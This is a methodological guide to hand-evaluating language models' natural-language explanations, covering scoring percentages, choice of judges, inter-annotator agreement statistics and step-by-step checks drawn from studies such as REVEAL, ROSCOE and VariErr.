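Camburu and colleagues' two explain-then-predict models did better. The plain version scored 49.8%, and the version with attention, which lets a network focus on particular words of the input as it writes, scored 64.27%. The researchers don't say how many of the first 100 labels each model got right. If each got about 80 right, as the models' accuracy on the full test set suggests, the intervals are roughly 40% to 60% and 53% to 74%.

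The 30-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is too large to attribute to sampling chance. The plain explain-then-predict model scores about 15 points from each of the other two, which is about the margin of error for a difference between two separate samples of this size. A paired test might settle those comparisons, but the three sets of items differ because each score covers only the items that model labelled correctly.

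The gap also has more than one possible cause, because the models differed both in the order of label and explanation and in how their settings were chosen. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy alone, and the other two models' settings for how well those models predicted the wording of human explanations.

### Which explanations to divide by

Leaving out the pairs a system labels wrongly can change which system ranks first, as it does in Kumar and Talukdar's results. Their system, NILE, writes three explanations for each pair, one for each label, and a second network uses them to choose the label. In a simpler version called NILE:post-hoc, a network chooses the label from the premise and hypothesis, and the system then shows the explanation written for that label. In NILE-PH, the second network's only input is the three explanations. As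 a baseline, Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict model with attention, using newer language models.

Five judges who were not experts in language processing marked each explanation as correct or incorrect. The table shows results for the first 100 SNLI test items. "Average" is the mean number of explanations the judges marked correct, and "unanimous" is the number that all five marked correct.

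| System | Right labels | Correct explanations, average | As share of right labels | Correct explanations, unanimous | As share of right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt baseline | 77 | 71.2 | 92.47% | 59 | 76.62% |
| NILE:post-hoc | 90 | 81.4 | 90.44% | 68 | 75.56% |
| NILE-PH (Independent) | 78 | 72.0 | 92.31% | 61 | 78.21% |

Out of all 100 items, NILE:post-hoc gave more correct explanations than the baseline, 81.4 to 71.2. Among the items each model labelled correctly, the baseline has the higher rate, 92.47% to 90.44%. NILE:post-hoc labelled 13 more items correctly and gave about 10 more correct explanations, a rate of 78% on the additional items. This is below its average on the other items, so its percentage falls. The baseline's percentage leaves out the 23 items it labelled wrongly.

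Both percentages are valid, but for different purposes. Someone who will use the system on new pairs needs the percentage of all items, because even a well-written explanation doesn't help them if the label is wrong. Someone studying how well a model explains the labels it gets right can use the percentage of correctly labelled items, and should report the number of those items alongside it.

Neither ranking is reliable with so few items. The baseline's 2-point lead is well within the margin of error. NILE:post-hoc's 10-point lead is also slightly smaller than the margin of error for two separate samples, and a paired test would require the verdicts on each item.

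### Averaged and unanimous verdicts

On items with correct labels, the baseline's score for the same explanations falls from 92.47% to 76.62% when all five judges have to agree. At least one judge objected to the explanation on 18 of these 77 items, although on average more than three of the five judges accepted it on those 18.

The share of explanations that all judges accept falls as judges are added, because each new judge may reject an explanation the others accepted. Unanimous scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable for this reason. If five judges each accepted 92.47% of the explanations independently, all five would accept only about 68%. All five actually accepted 77%, so some of their objections were to the same explanations.

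Requiring unanimity can also change a ranking. The baseline scores slightly higher than NILE-PH when judgments are averaged, but slightly lower when every judge must accept an explanation. The unanimous count suits a reader who wants explanations that nobody objects to, while the average shows how often a typical judge is satisfied. Agreement statistics, covered in the next section, can help show whether the objections came from careless judging or real differences of opinion.

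Adding judges doesn't increase the number of items in the sample. Five judges reading 100 explanations give 500 verdicts, but treating these as 500 separate items would shrink the margin of error from 10 points to about 4 even though no items were added. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* avoids this by averaging the three judges' scores for each item before calculating the standard error from the 360 averages. Several explanations of one item shouldn't be treated as separate items either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, each claim has three explanations, which provide less evidence about new claims than explanations of three separate claims would.

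### Why 64.27% and 92.47% are not comparable

Kumar and Talukdar list two scores for the explain-then-predict model with attention, the 64.27% that Camburu and colleagues reported and the 92.47% from their own version. Both are shares of the items with right labels, and both come from the first 100 test items. It would be easy to conclude that the explanations had improved by 28 points, but three things changed at once:

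- **The model.** Camburu and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. Kumar and Talukdar used GPT-2 to write the explanations and RoBERTa to choose the labels, two larger networks that had already learned from a great deal of text.
- **The judges.** Camburu graded the 2018 explanations alone. Kumar and Talukdar averaged the verdicts of five non-experts.
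- **The scoring.** The 2018 scores include partial credit. In a yes-or-no check, a judge who finds an unfinished explanation good enough gives it a full point.

Nobody can tell from the two percentages how much each change contributed. To find out, the same judges would have to score both sets of explanations under the same rule. Kumar and Talukdar treat only the rebuilt baseline as directly comparable with NILE.

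### What to report

Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites. For a hand-check of explanations, a reader needs at least the following:

1. How the researchers chose the items, with a list of them, and how many different premises or questions they include.
2. How many labels or answers the model got right in the sample, and its accuracy on the full test set.
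3. The number of correct explanations, both out of all items and out of those with right labels.
4. The scoring rule, including what happens to partial arguments and to explanations of wrong labels.
5. How many judges read each explanation, and whether the score is an average, a majority or a unanimous count.
6. A 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, with an adjustment if several items share a premise.
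7. For two models on the same items, the number of items that only one of them got right, the difference with its interval, and the result of a paired test. If there are more than two models, the number of comparisons as well.

For the invented example above, one sentence covers the last point: "Model A gave correct explanations for 70 of 100 items and model B for 60, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19, McNemar mid-p = 0.027), with 15 items explained correctly only by A and 5 only by B."

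## Choosing judges and handling disagreement

The judges are usually the researchers themselves, paid online workers (crowdworkers), trained annotators or specialists in logic. They differ in cost, in skill and in whether they have a stake in the result.

### Four kinds of judge

Researchers who judge explanations for their own study need no training, because they wrote the criteria. Ye and Durrett, for example, checked the HotpotQA explanations in their study themselves. But such judges may be biased. Many explanations are borderline, and a researcher who knows that the new system wrote one may judge it too leniently.

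Crowdworkers have no stake in the result and cost little. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid about $15 an hour, or 20 cents for five acceptability verdicts and 25 cents for a longer list of questions about one explanation. At those rates, having three workers judge each of 100 explanations costs $12 for acceptability verdicts or $75 for the longer list. But workers' skill varies a lot. The first 17 people to take the researchers' entrance test scored between 5 and 14 out of 18.

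Trained annotators take longer than crowdworkers. The four judges in VariErr (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. Each spent about 15 hours judging 1,933 explanations, or about 28 seconds per explanation, while crowdworkers took 7 or 8 seconds to judge whether an explanation was acceptable. The MNLI pairs in VariErr are also harder to read than photo captions.

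Specialists in logic are the hardest judges to find. Valentino and colleagues used researchers in language processing and computational semantics because their judges had to translate sentences into first-order logic. Only 20 explanations per dataset went to both judges.

For caption pairs like those in SNLI, crowdworkers who have passed a test are probably good enough, since most of the reasoning relies on everyday knowledge. Checking formal validity requires specialists. A study's authors can also judge, if they don't know which system wrote each explanation.

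### Preparing the judges

Blinding means hiding the source of an explanation from the judge. Someone else removes the system names and shuffles the explanations. Jiang and colleagues did this when one of them scored explanations that GPT-3 had written for 35 items, using two ways of prompting. In VariErr, the judges saw one another's explanations without names, mixed with their own.

Blinding judges to which system wrote each explanation can't hide style, so a judge will soon recognise a system that always writes longer explanations. Blinding also doesn't help when the judge is an author who hopes that models in general will do well, unless the sample also contains explanations by people.

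A pilot round shows whether judges understand the criteria. For *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had 13 annotators check language models' step-by-step answers. They ran three pilot rounds to select and train annotators and improve the instructions, then discarded the pilot verdicts. The pilots also showed that some annotators should do only one of the two tasks, either checking the logic or comparing facts with Wikipedia.

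Wiegreffe and colleagues used qualification tests instead. Workers answered up to 18 questions about sample explanations and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 11. For NLI, they also had to get 7 out of 8 right on a test of the task itself. During the study, the researchers removed workers who were implausibly fast or whose removal substantially raised agreement. Removing workers to raise agreement is risky because it can exclude a careful judge who sees problems that the others miss, and it makes the remaining judges look more reliable than they were.

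Jacovi and colleagues also asked judges to write a reason for every verdict. This slows judges down, but the reasons show whether someone who rejected an explanation found a real fault or misread the question.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the percentage of explanations on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judges disagree about which explanations are faulty. Suppose two judges each accept 90 of 100 explanations:

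| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: incorrect** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two judges agree on 90 of 100 explanations, their raw agreement is 90%. But two judges who each accepted 90% of the explanations at random would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

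Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the judges had both accepted 45 explanations and both rejected 45, with the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. B would then reject 45 of the 50 explanations that A rejects, compared with 5 of 10 in the table.

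When nearly everything passes, kappa can also understate agreement. If B accepted all 100 explanations and A accepted 90, kappa would be 0, even though they agreed on 90 of them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers legal reasoning, two judges gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time on one question and were never more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11.

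Some researchers therefore switch to another statistic. *RupeeBias* (2026), whose judges accepted almost every translation they saw, uses a version of kappa that depends only on raw agreement and the number of categories. For two categories it is twice the raw agreement minus 1, or 0.80 for the table above. This avoids the collapse but only rescales raw agreement. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which is 0.88 for the same table. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes AC1 as more stable when one category dominates, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that it rests on a different model of chance and so can't simply replace kappa.

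So the same 100 pairs of verdicts give 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88. It is safest to publish the table itself, which shows that both judges rejected only 5 of the 15 explanations that at least one of them rejected.

Studies with more than two judges often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be interpreted much like kappa, and it still works when some judges skip some items.

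### Why the published figures differ

*LITEX* (2025) has one of the highest agreement figures in the table, but its task is to sort e-SNLI explanations into eight types of reasoning, not to judge whether they are correct. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" belongs under word meaning, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" belongs under logical conflict. The table also includes agreement figures from studies that judge quality.

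| Study | Judges | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Durrett | Authors, 100 shared items | Is the explanation factual? | κ = 0.85 |
| Valentino and colleagues | Specialists, 20 shared items per dataset | Which of five logical classes? | 70%, 70% and 75% raw |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Trained annotators, five per item | Does a source support this step? | α = 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Trained annotators, five per item | Does this step follow logically? | α = 0.46 |
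| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Crowdworkers, three per item | Is GPT-3's NLI explanation acceptable? | α = 0.52 |
| *LITEX* | Two trained annotators, 201 explanations | Which of eight types of reasoning? | κ = 0.862 |

Ye and Durrett's judges had an easy question to answer, because they compared names, dates and numbers with a few short paragraphs that contained everything they needed. About 80% of the explanations in the full set were factual. If that also held for the shared items, a kappa of 0.85 corresponds to raw agreement of about 95%.

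Chance agreement is lower with five classes than with two, so the 70% to 75% agreement from Valentino and colleagues can't be compared directly with 95%. If both judges used the classes about as often as the published results suggest, kappa would be roughly 0.6 to 0.7. That is higher than the kappa in the invented example, where the judges agreed 90% of the time. With only 20 shared items, though, 70% has a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%.

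The annotators in Jacovi and colleagues' study had to decide how much outside knowledge to allow. The researchers examined the steps on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. Among disputes over sources, 26% involved general knowledge or inference and 24% involved the definitions of the labels. Among disputes over logic, 42% involved a calculation or a unit of measurement. Most of the logical steps were correct, which also lowers alpha.

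Annotators can agree on an explanation's type, such as a claim about word meaning, and still disagree about whether the explanation is correct. The kappa of 0.862 measures agreement on type, so it doesn't show how reliably people can judge correctness.

More specific questions don't always produce more agreement. Crowdworkers who judged GPT-3's NLI explanations for Wiegreffe and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.52 on whether an explanation was acceptable, but only 0.04 on whether its new information was relevant to justifying the label. The researchers had deliberately let the workers decide what "relevant" meant.

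### Preferred is not the same as correct

Judges can also compare two explanations and pick the better one. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way on 250 random SNLI pairs and 250 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They gave the model the right answer and a few example explanations, then had it write one explanation by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next word).

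Three crowdworkers then compared each of GPT-3's explanations with the dataset's own. CommonsenseQA has two sets of gold explanations, CoS-E and ECQA. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with dataset examples in GPT-3's prompt and then with examples they had written.

| Gold explanations | Examples in the prompt | Preferred gold | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
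| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| ECQA | From the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |

Better examples improved GPT-3's explanations everywhere, and workers then preferred them to CoS-E's by a wide margin. But many CoS-E explanations are barely sentences. For the question "What is the result of applying for job?", the gold explanation is "being employed applying for job". All three workers preferred GPT-3's "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." GPT-3's explanation is better English, but it mostly repeats the question and answer.

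The researchers also asked whether GPT-3's explanations were acceptable in themselves. The CommonsenseQA explanations won or tied 93% of the comparisons with CoS-E, but only 46.3% of them satisfied all three workers, and 77.9% satisfied at least two. For SNLI, 31.5% satisfied all three and 51.0% satisfied at least two.

A preference only ranks two explanations, and both may be wrong, or both may be correct and differ in length or style. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man with an oven mitt is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking something to eat. The gold explanation is about kitchens, meat and hot utensils, while GPT-3 wrote, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of three workers preferred GPT-3's explanation, perhaps just because it is more direct. Agreement on preferences was also low for e-SNLI, with an alpha of 0.2 in the second comparison.

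Good ratings also don't mean that the model could have found the answer itself. When asked for labels without explanations, GPT-3 got only 46% of the SNLI pairs right, and workers rated its explanations about equally well whether or not it had labeled the pair correctly. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its scores are out of date, but a comparison between two current models has the same limits. Such a comparison is still a quick way to choose between systems, at about 30 seconds per pair.

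### Errors and defensible differences

Careful people sometimes choose different labels for the same pair because the text allows it, which researchers call label variation. Low agreement therefore doesn't always mean poor judging. To tell label variation from error, researchers need to know why each person chose a label.

Jiang and colleagues collected these reasons in LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 MNLI pairs and 1,415 explanations. At least ten people labelled each pair and explained their own choices. In one example, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One person chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another chose neutral because "most" could be two out of three. A third chose contradiction because one issue wouldn't win anyone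 a large following overnight.

In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, on three pairs, whose explanations showed a plain misreading. The dataset doesn't measure how common label variation is in MNLI, though, since 110 of its 122 pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The other 12 had unanimous labels in MNLI, but the new annotators gave even these different labels, for legitimate reasons.

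VariErr adds a test for errors. Annotators explained their labels in a first round, then judged everyone's explanations, including their own, in a second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if no one who explained it still accepts their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors.

In one premise, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. All four judges rejected the explanation for entailment, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four accepted the two explanations for neutral, which were that the text gives no maximum. The explanation for contradiction was "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." Its writer rejected it on rereading, so the label counts as an error, but two of the other three judges accepted it. If the other judges' verdicts had decided the matter,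 contradiction would have been a valid label.

The writer's second opinion is useful but not decisive, because people can abandon a defensible reading or stand by a bad one. Writers still accepted 92 of the 153 neutral explanations that either they or a majority of their peers rejected.

When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed explanations that the writers themselves rejected, agreement on labels rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only explanations that other judges accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because peers tend to reject unusual labels. Even then, pairs had 1.28 labels on average, so some variation remained. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, and *EVADE* uses language models instead of people for both.

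Some of the disagreement in VariErr arose because some judges were stricter than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to the second-round verdicts and found that acceptance varied about as much between judges as between pairs, and hardly depended on who had written the explanation. Their estimates imply that a fairly strict judge would accept a typical explanation about 77% of the time and a fairly lenient one about 97% of the time (one standard deviation either side of the average). These figures are rough because there were only four judges.

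Chew and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that annotators have stable, individual interpretations, and they recommend keeping the different labels. That seems right for readings like those of the Stephanopoulos pair. But a judge who rejects more explanations overall may just apply a stricter standard for "makes sense", and clearer criteria could reduce that difference. Having all the judges rate the same 20 or 30 explanations at the start would reveal the difference.

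### Same label, different reasons

People also choose the same label for different reasons. One LiveNLI premise is from someone sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One person chose contradiction because the text is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter's dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found such differences in about 13% of the pairs.

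*LITEX* reports a much higher share, with explanations of more than one type for 61.2% of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs that had three explanations each. But explanations of different types can give almost the same reason. One annotator wrote that "with a pile of coconuts" implies being near it, and another wrote that if someone is with the coconuts, they are near them. *LITEX* classes the first as word meaning and the second as knowledge about the world. Jiang and colleagues counted reasons as different only if they relied on different parts of the sentences or different assumptions.

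By either count, a judge shouldn't reject an explanation just because it differs from the gold one. It may give another good reason.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight types to LiveNLI and VariErr and found that people also gave similar reasons for different labels. For example, two annotators might both note that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chooses neutral and the other chooses contradiction. They differ only on what the labels mean, so clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

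### What to do with disputed explanations

Judges should first give their verdicts independently, with a short reason for each, and researchers should calculate agreement before anyone discusses them, as in *RupeeBias*. The reasons then suggest how to handle each dispute:

1. **Discuss it** if someone may have misread the text, made a mistake in a calculation or misunderstood the criteria. This can correct real errors, but it takes time, and a confident or senior judge may talk the others round. Keep the original verdicts.
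2. **Keep the distribution of verdicts** if each side has a defensible reading, for example "three of five judges accepted it". This preserves label variation, but it takes more judges per item, and it preserves careless verdicts too unless someone has checked the reasons.
3. **Set it aside** if the text or the criteria don't settle the question. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of their answers into a separate set for this reason and tested automatic checkers only on the rest. The remaining verdicts are more reliable, but the sample loses many of its hardest cases.

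Leaving out explanations that judges disagree on can change the headline result substantially. Suppose judges accept 70 of 100 explanations, reject 12 and can't agree on 18. Without the disputed ones, 85% are correct (70 of 82). Counting them all as incorrect gives 70%, and counting them all as correct gives 88%. A study that leaves out disputed explanations should report this range alongside its main figure.

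## Checking explanations that have several steps

Judges who disagree about a long explanation may be objecting to different parts of it. Two example answers from Jacovi and colleagues show how much a single verdict leaves out. One question asks whether "Jamison Crowder changed direction in the backfield" is plausible. The answer is that Crowder is a baseball player and changing direction in the backfield is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. Another question asks whether a black widow would have use for peaches. The answer is that a black widow is a spider and peaches are a fruit, and "thus" it would have use for them.

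Both explanations are wrong. The one about Crowder reasons correctly but starts from a false fact about his sport, which is American football. Looking up the sport would fix it. The facts about spiders and peaches are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, so looking up facts wouldn't fix that explanation.

Jacovi and colleagues judge each step and call the whole chain correct only if every relevant step is correct. This makes sense when each step depends on earlier ones, because one bad step then leaves the answer without support. The rule is harsher on an explanation that gives two separate reasons. In NLI, one good argument is enough to show a contradiction, but an explanation that adds a false second argument is still marked incorrect.

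### How small error rates add up

If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is fully correct with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, about 84% of chains are fully correct at an average length of 3.4 steps, but only 44% are at 16 steps.

| Share of steps correct | 3.4 steps | 16 steps | 51 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 84% | 44% | 7% |
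| 99% | 97% | 85% | 60% |

Errors tend to cluster within chains, because a hard question can cause mistakes in several steps. If 100 chains of 16 steps contain 80 faulty steps, 95% of the steps are correct. The number of fully correct chains could be 95, if the faults all fall in five chains, or only 20, if each falls in a different chain. A study should therefore report the share of correct chains as well as the share of correct steps.

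Judges' own mistakes add up in the same way. A judge who wrongly rejects 2% of good steps will reject about 7% of flawless chains of 3.4 steps and 64% of those of 51 steps.

### The REVEAL protocol

Jacovi and colleagues' dataset of judged answers is called REVEAL. For each step, the judges answer up to four questions, in this order:

1. **Relevance.** Might the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step can't make the chain fail.
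2. **Type.** Does the step bring in a new fact, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
3. **Support.** If it brings in a fact, does a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or do none of these? Only full support counts as correct. The judges read up to three paragraphs and stop at one that fully supports or contradicts the step.
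4. **Inference.** If it draws an inference, does that follow from the question and the earlier steps?

The judges check facts and inferences in separate tasks. Checking a fact means reading closely to compare a sentence with a paragraph, while checking an inference means asking what the argument lacks. Jacovi and colleagues found that these two ways of thinking can interfere with each other.

When judges check an inference, they assume that all the stated facts are true. For example, one answer to whether California or Texas has more people gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct because 39.53 is larger than 39.24. If judges also rejected the inference, they would count one mistake twice and wrongly record an error in comparing the numbers. When a step contains both a fact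 and an inference, judges also assume that the inference is right while they check the fact.

Steps after a faulty inference get no verdict on their logic. The black widow answer ends with "So the answer is yes", which follows from the bad step before it. Marking it correct would give credit for a conclusion with no support, and marking it incorrect would count the same mistake twice. Leaving these steps unmarked doesn't change the chain's overall verdict, since the chain has already failed, but any new and unrelated mistake in their logic goes unrecorded. Judges also find it hard to ignore an earlier mistake. Among the inferences on which they agreed too little for a verdict, 29% came after an invalid inference.

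### What the REVEAL judges found

The questions come in roughly equal numbers from four sets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take unstated steps to answer, and the MuSiQue questions used here require linking two facts. In Sports Understanding, the task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Fermi questions call for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The answers come from three language models, Flan-PaLM (2022), a version of GPT-3 (2022) and Flan-UL2 (2023).

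Five people judged each answer in each task. Each person took five to ten minutes to judge one step, so an average answer needed roughly one and a half to three hours of work in total.

In the part of the dataset with high agreement, 200 of 1,002 answers (about 20%) were fully correct. At least one fact lacked full support in 77.3% of the answers, and 18.5% contained a faulty inference. On the dataset's website, Jacovi and colleagues add that the reasoning was often wrong even when the final answer was right.

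The formula for independent errors works fairly well here. The judges found full support for 43.8% of the factual steps, and each answer had about two factual steps. If errors were independent, about 20% of answers would have full support for every fact, and the actual share was 22.7%.

But an unsupported statement can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true and 19 were false. For example, "Cricketers do not kick field goals" is true, but none of the retrieved paragraphs confirmed it. If about half of all the unsupported steps were true, at least 64% of factual steps would be true instead of 44%, and around 40% of answers would have all their facts right. These are rough estimates from a small sample. The 20% figure is best understood as the share of answers that judges could confirm from a few paragraphs of Wikipedia.

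That share also depends on the mix of questions. Wikipedia covers the subjects of StrategyQA, MuSiQue and Sports Understanding well, but Fermi questions are designed to need figures that are hard to find. An unsupported step in a Fermi answer is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than one in a Sports Understanding answer. The models are also several years old, so the result is not an estimate for current ones.

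### Nine kinds of error

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the errors in step-by-step explanations into nine types, so that a reader can see what went wrong in a step and not only that it was incorrect. Experts looked for these errors in explanations for five datasets: e-SNLI, two sets of common-sense questions about everyday stories (SemEval and CosmosQA), DROP (questions that require counting or sorting facts in a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics). GPT-3 wrote the explanations for the first four datasets, and those for GSM8K came from an existing collection of model outputs.

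The table gives the percentage of explanations with each type of error, calculated from the published counts. One explanation can have several types.

| Type of error | e-SNLI (151) | SemEval (209) | CosmosQA (195) | DROP (210) | GSM8K (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: faulty or unnatural wording | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Factuality: contradicts details in the given text | 10 | 15 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
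| Hallucination: adds something wrong or irrelevant | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Redundancy: true, but the answer doesn't need it | 9 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Repetition: restates an earlier step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing step: omits something the answer needs | 26 | 32 | 51 | 52 | 41 |
| Coherency: steps conflict or don't follow | 11 | 8 | 25 | 10 | 29 |
| Common sense: lacks or misuses general knowledge | 3 | <1 | 9 | 1 | 29 |
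| Arithmetic: miscalculates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Missing steps were the most common error in every dataset, and judging only the steps that are present can miss them. The incomplete explanation "Dogs are animals" from the beach example would pass, because its only step is true and relevant. REVEAL's judges can catch an omission only if a later inference fails because of it. It is safer to also ask whether anything is missing from the chain as a whole.

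In GSM8K, only 7 of 200 explanations contained a miscalculation, while 58 had a common-sense error. In one example, a couple shares ten diaper changes a day equally. The explanation correctly gives the wife five, but then gives the husband fifteen. Its arithmetic is correct, but it adds five to ten when it should subtract.

The e-SNLI figures may partly reflect the prompt. One of the sample explanations shown to GPT-3 was "Salsa di pomodoro is made of peppers", for a premise about tomato sauce. A model that imitates its examples could write similarly incorrect explanations.

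An example about a woman called Shelley shows how one gap can produce several types of error. Shelley, who comes from Virginia, is visiting an unnamed city with a well-known market "where they throw the fish", and she goes home next Tuesday. The question is whether she is likely to be near the Pacific this weekend. The market is Pike Place in Seattle, so the answer is yes. GPT-3's explanation has five steps, shortened here:

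1. *No, it isn't likely.* This is the wrong answer, and the later steps don't support it, which makes it a coherency error.
2. *Shelley is from Virginia, on the East Coast.* This is true but redundant, because she isn't at home.
3. *The Pacific is on the West Coast.* This is true and useful.
4. *The city with the market could be anywhere in the world.* This is a common-sense error, because the model fails to connect the thrown fish with Seattle. The statement also undermines the first step, since "anywhere" includes the Pacific coast.
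5. *Tuesday is her travel day, so she probably won't travel this weekend.* This is a sound inference, but it supports the opposite answer, because she will still be in Seattle.

The explanation also omits the step that the market is in Seattle. If it were included, the third and fifth steps would make a good argument for "yes". A judge would lose this information by only marking the explanation wrong, or by counting four separate errors without noting their common cause.

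Golovneva and colleagues first tried crowdworkers, but struggled to get accurate labels even when paying more than $30 an hour. Their experts took about two and a half minutes per explanation. REVEAL's judges took much longer, but they also had to compare facts with Wikipedia and write out their reasons.

### Right conclusions from flawed premises

Judges can also split each step into a premise and a conclusion. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, did this for 50 chains in which five open-source models tried to solve altered versions of well-known puzzles. They sorted the steps into five classes:

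| Class | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right |
| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or earlier finding | None |

In one altered puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle and all walk clockwise, and the question is how likely two of them are to collide head-on. The answer is zero, whereas in the familiar version each ant picks a direction at random and the answer is 3/4. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave 3/4 for the altered version. This is a compounded failure because their premise, that each ant has two choices, distorts the puzzle and leads to a wrong conclusion. If a model had instead written that no two ants will collide because ants always avoid each other, its conclusion would have been right only by luck.

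About half of the steps were logically sound, and fewer than 6% reached a correct conclusion from a faulty premise. These steps still matter because a judge who checks only conclusions will pass them, and the same premise may give a wrong answer to another puzzle.

Each pair of the three human judges gave the same label to between 89% and 93% of steps. The judges were told to mark an error when in doubt, which may have made agreement easier but also made the models look worse.

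The classes are ambiguous, however, because a "right conclusion" could be one that is true or one that is validly derived from its premise. In the ant puzzle, the models' arithmetic is valid if each ant really does have two choices, so REVEAL's judges would accept the inference and reject only the premise. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave their human judges a label for conclusions that are wrong because of a flawed premise, but told an automatic checker to assume that the premise was true when it assessed the conclusion. Taken literally, that instruction would move the ant puzzle from "compounded failure" to "fortuitous correctness". This difference may be one reason the checker agreed with the human labels only 71% of the time. Anyone who uses the classes should decide beforehand which meaning of "right conclusion" applies.

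### Finding the first wrong step

Later mistakes often follow from an earlier one, so some researchers look only for the first wrong step in a chain. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about players who swap positions in a football match. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, the goalkeeper, and the model writes that Claire is now the left midfielder. That is the first wrong step, since she should be the right midfielder. At the end, the model again puts Claire at left midfield, but this follows from the earlier mistake.

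OpenAI's GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each chain, and a human inspector then read that step and everything before it, looking for an earlier error. The inspector agreed with GPT-5.6's choice in 169 of 180 chains, or 93.9% (95% interval about 89% to 97%), including 87 of 90 on logic puzzles and 82 of 90 on mathematics.

This is much quicker than having several people mark every step, but the inspector already knew which step the model had chosen. People tend to accept a reasonable suggestion, so agreement would probably be lower than 93.9% if the inspector and the model had searched independently. A fairer test would have someone mark the first wrong step in 30 or 40 chains before seeing GPT-5.6's choice.

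Chains that the model passes also need checking. The inspector read 30 chains in which GPT-5.6 had found no error and confirmed that 29 had none. The other was too ambiguous to settle. This is encouraging, but with only 29 chains, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 12%.

Labeling the first wrong step works best when the answer comes last. In the Shelley example, the wrong answer comes first, so judges would label that step and miss the gap in knowledge about the fish market. When a model gives its answer before its explanation, judges should set the answer aside and start with the first reason.

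### Where one step ends

All four studies treat roughly one sentence as a step. Wen and colleagues split the text at full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and line breaks. They don't split at decimal points or at the exclamation mark in a factorial such as 5!, and they join very short fragments to the next step.

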